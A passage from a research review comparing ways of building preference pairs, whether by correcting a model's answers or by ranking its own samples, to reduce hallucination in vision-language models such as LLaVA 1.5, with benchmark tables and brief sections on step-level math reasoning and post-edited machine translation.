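| Rewriting the chosen response only | 11.3 | 9.8 | 79.3 |
| Rewriting both responses | 15.6 | 12.4 | 78.4 |
| Replacing claims in both responses | 5.9 | 3.1 | 82.1 |

Rewriting only the chosen response gives an ordinary correction pair, with the policy's original answer as the rejected response. This method came within 1.6 points of claim-by-claim ranking, or about five descriptions out of 300, although claim-by-claim ranking had a clearly lower share of false mentions. Correction did much better than ranking whole responses.

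But the larger model had help only with claim-by-claim ranking, where it received one short question at a time. For rewriting, it had to find the errors in a whole description unaided. In HSA-DPO's tests, described earlier, a corrector did far better once it knew where the errors were. When neither job includes such help, the figures to compare are 25.5% for ranking and 11.3% for correction. He and colleagues did not test ranking against an outside corrector that first checked the description claim by claim, which is the comparison needed to show that ranking is better.

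The results got worse when the larger model also rewrote the rejected response. He and colleagues examined the errors it inserted and found that they differed in type from the policy's own, with some types much more common than others. This supports the argument that a rejected response should contain mistakes the policy makes.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, topic-level preference rewriting, which combines features of both sources. The policy writes several descriptions, splits them into claims and groups the claims by topic. For each topic, it then answers a question such as "How many cups are on the table?" several times, and the larger model scores every answer. The method puts the highest-scoring claims into one copy of a description and the lowest-scoring ones into another, and the policy rewords both copies to read smoothly. The chosen response can take the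 number of cups from one answer and the fruit from another, so no single sample has to be right about everything.

Both extra steps were important. Leaving out the separate questions raised the response rate from 5.9% to 12.6%, and pasting the claims in without rewording raised it to 35.5%. The chosen response is edited text, but every fact in it comes from the policy, so if the policy always answers "three" when asked about the cups, the method cannot change the answer to "two".

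### RLAIF-V on the RLHF-V prompts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues compared their ranking method with the best-known set of human corrections. They took the prompts from the released RLHF-V data and trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on three kinds of pair:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | AMBER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The answer the person corrected | 28.5 | 12.3 | 76.4 |
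| LLaVA 1.5's better sample | LLaVA 1.5's worse sample | 10.1 | 4.7 | 80.1 |
| Human correction | LLaVA 1.5's worse sample | 25.7 | 11.8 | 73.3 |

Ranking won by a wide margin on both tests, but none of the three datasets contains corrections of LLaVA 1.5's own answers. In the first row, the two responses are similar, but other models made the errors. In the third row, LLaVA 1.5 made the errors, but the chosen response is an edited version of another model's description, so the wording differs throughout. The pairs in the third row are therefore more like those with GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers than like corrections. To produce corrections of LLaVA 1.5's answers, a person would have had to edit its responses to the same prompts.

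In this experiment, reusing somebody else's corrections still cut hallucinations by nearly half from the untrained model's 54.5%, but ranking the model's own samples with an open judge did much better. This agrees with Yu, Xu and colleagues' test, where reference answers gave worse results than their model's own samples.

Even so, adding either the RLHF-V corrections or the HA-DPO pairs to the ranked pairs reduced hallucinations on Object HalBench more than using the ranked pairs alone. The corrections therefore contained something useful that the ranked pairs lacked, even though they did worse by themselves. But adding them also made the training set larger, and more ranked pairs might have brought some of the same gain. Mixing rarely helped in the fixed-budget tests by Banerjee and colleagues.

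### Pairs written by other models

In the third row of RLAIF-V's test, only the chosen response came from outside the model, so the two responses differed in style as well as accuracy. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, from June 2026, includes an experiment that changes the source of both responses.

The method, ViPSy, normally ranks descriptions that the policy writes with a visual cue in view. The cue is a list of objects that are probably in the image. To make it, the policy describes the image several times, and an image generator draws a picture from each description. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 72B, compares each drawing with the original and notes the objects they share. Objects that keep recurring go into the cue. The researchers kept the cue the same and had other models write the eight candidate descriptions in place of the policy, LLaVA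 1.5 7B:

| Author of both responses | Average of five hallucination measures | Average of three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.2 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, the policy itself | 3.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 16.0 | 42.1 |

All three outside models are far more capable than LLaVA 1.5, yet training it on pairs of their responses left three to four times as much hallucination as training it on pairs of its own. Style differences within pairs can't be the main reason, because the same model always wrote both responses. The policy may have learned less from the outside models' text because it would rarely write such text itself. A capable model also makes fewer mistakes, so its worst description may contain little worth rejecting. Correcting the policy's own answers avoids the second problem entirely, and avoids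 most of the first if the edits are small.

The cue itself is perhaps more relevant to the choice between the sources. The average hallucination measure was 3.7 when the policy wrote its candidates with a cue and 7.1 when it wrote them without one. Like a correction, the cue carries knowledge from a larger model, but the policy writes every word of the pair. A cue can therefore provide some of the benefit of an outside corrector without using the corrector's text.

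Rewording preference pairs seems to make training less effective even when the facts stay the same. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) describes SENTINEL, a method that builds pairs from the policy's own sentences. In one test, a GPT model rewrote the pairs, as in HA-DPO. Both responses in each pair became much less probable under the policy. Training then ended at a higher loss, and the model did not learn to separate good responses from bad ones as well.

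*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, by contrast, found that inserting false sentences into reference answers instead of the model's own descriptions did not change performance. The two responses share most of their text in either case, so the inserted sentences are still the main difference. In the two tests where outside answers clearly did harm, only the chosen response came from outside. Outside text seems to do the most harm when it distinguishes the two responses, which is a point in favour of small corrections.

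A small change is not enough, however. In the same study, swapping one object word worked less well than inserting a false sentence. The researchers think the swaps produced mistakes too ridiculous for the model to learn from. Real errors that a corrector finds in the policy's answers wouldn't have this problem.

### Benchmark tables across methods

Papers on hallucination usually include a table comparing many finished methods. The next table combines the LLaVA 1.5 7B results from two such tables, one from Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) and one from the ViPSy paper (2026). All figures are percentages.

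| Method | Source of the pairs | Object HalBench, 2025 table | Object HalBench, 2026 table | AMBER hallucination, 2025 table | AMBER hallucination, 2026 table | AMBER coverage, 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.0 | 51.3 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 51.6 |
| HA-DPO | Corrections, with both responses reworded | 53.3 | 39.0 | 35.6 | 30.9 | 52.1 |
| RLAIF-V | Ranked own samples | 14.7 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 50.4 |
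| OPA-DPO | Corrections and ranked samples | 14.0 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 45.5 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' method | Ranked own samples, error-free when chosen | 12.3 | – | 13.6 | – | 48.6 |
| Topic-level rewriting | Own claims, recombined | – | 11.0 | – | 20.4 | – |
| SENTINEL | Own sentences, checked by detectors | – | 5.3 | – | 13.6 | – |
| ViPSy | Own samples, written with a cue | – | 4.0 | – | 9.6 | – |

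The methods in the table differ in almost everything, so the apparent advantage of those that use the policy's own text may have other causes. OPA-DPO, for example, used less than a third as many prompts as RLAIF-V. The judges and correctors range from GPT-4 to small object detectors, and several methods use special loss functions. OPA-DPO also draws on both sources, so its results don't isolate the effect of corrections.

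Reported hallucination rates for the same method vary between papers. On Object HalBench, RLAIF-V's rate is 10.5% in the original paper, 8.5% in the table by He and colleagues, 8.6% in the ViPSy paper and 14.7% in the evaluation by Yu, Xu and colleagues. Topic-level rewriting scored 4.0% according to its developers, using their full 20,000 pairs, and 11.0% in the ViPSy paper. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between the leading methods, so a ranking from one table may not hold in another.

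A low hallucination rate can also hide a loss of detail. OPA-DPO has the lowest AMBER hallucination rate in the 2025 table and also the lowest coverage. Its developers measured a fall in coverage from 51.6% to 47.9% of the annotated objects, which is smaller than the fall Yu, Xu and colleagues measured, but in both evaluations the OPA-DPO model covered fewer objects than the RLAIF-V model. OPA-DPO also lost more coverage for each point of hallucination removed. In the 2025 table, RLAIF-V cut the hallucination rate by 18.5 points and lost 1.2 points of coverage, while OPA-DPO cut it by 23.3 points and lost 6.1.

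RLAIF-V also had losses in the ViPSy paper's wider tests. Its score on CV-Bench, which tests basic visual skills, fell from 61.9% to 42.4%, while OPA-DPO's fell only to 59.5%. On HallusionBench, which uses illusions and misleading questions, RLAIF-V dropped from 46.8% to 35.1%, while OPA-DPO rose slightly to 47.9%. Ranking itself is unlikely to be the cause, because SENTINEL and ViPSy also use the policy's own text and kept or improved their scores on both tests.

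In the ViPSy paper's results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, neither source of preference data consistently led to lower hallucination rates. On Object HalBench, HSA-DPO, which trains on corrections, had a rate of 5.0%, compared with 3.3% for SENTINEL and 2.6% for ViPSy, which both use the model's own ranked samples. On AMBER, OPA-DPO, which also trains on corrections, had a rate of 9.4%, close to ViPSy's 9.2% and lower than SENTINEL's 11.9%.

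### Newer vision-language models

LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, and nearly every vision-language comparison of ranking with correction uses it. Newer models start with far fewer hallucinations and gain less. The ViPSy researchers trained four of them and used the same average of five hallucination measures as before:

| Policy | Before training | After ViPSy | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
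| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 25.2 | 3.7 | 85 |
| Kimi-VL A3B | 11.5 | 8.7 | 24 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 8.7 | 6.8 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9.5 | 8.2 | 14 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 7B | 6.7 | 5.8 | 12 |

After training, LLaVA 1.5 scored better on this average than any of the newer models. This result reflects the benchmarks as much as the method, because all five measures reward cautious descriptions. The experiment did not test corrections, so it does not show whether they would remove more of the remaining errors. They might, if those errors appear in every sample.

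### Reasoning and translation

In reasoning, the closest comparisons are between methods that train on single steps of a solution. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to detect and correct wrong steps in mathematics problems, and compares them with models trained by Step-DPO, an earlier method that learns from pairs of individual steps. On problems unlike the training data, Step-DPO lowered the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on one benchmark and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on another, while both versions of the new method kept or improved accuracy in every case. The two versions performed similarly, which the researchers take as a sign that corrections the model generates itself provide much of the benefit.

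The trained Llama 3.1 8B model solved more problems than models trained with earlier self-correction methods, even though it revised its answers less often and caught a smaller share of its errors. More correction therefore does not explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the earlier methods, which rely on supervised fine-tuning, taught models to imitate correction even when nothing was wrong.

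Companies already pay people to edit machine translations, which gives researchers a ready supply of corrections. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier research found pairwise preferences between translations less reliable than other forms of human feedback, such as ratings on a five-point scale. An editor, by contrast, produces a translation meant to be better than the machine's. The researchers used these edits as preference pairs, and the model moved toward the edited style and away from typical machine output. Results were best when they fine-tuned the model on the edited translations before preference training, the same order as in OPA-DPO.

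However, the edits have to suit the model being trained. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS 120B on people's edits of an older system's translations into Hindi. DPO left the share of translations that passed every quality check almost unchanged (−0.4 points), while a loss designed for outdated corrections raised it by 14.9 points. Neither translation study compared edits with rankings of the model's own samples. A translator could provide both in one sitting by judging several drafts of a sentence and editing one.
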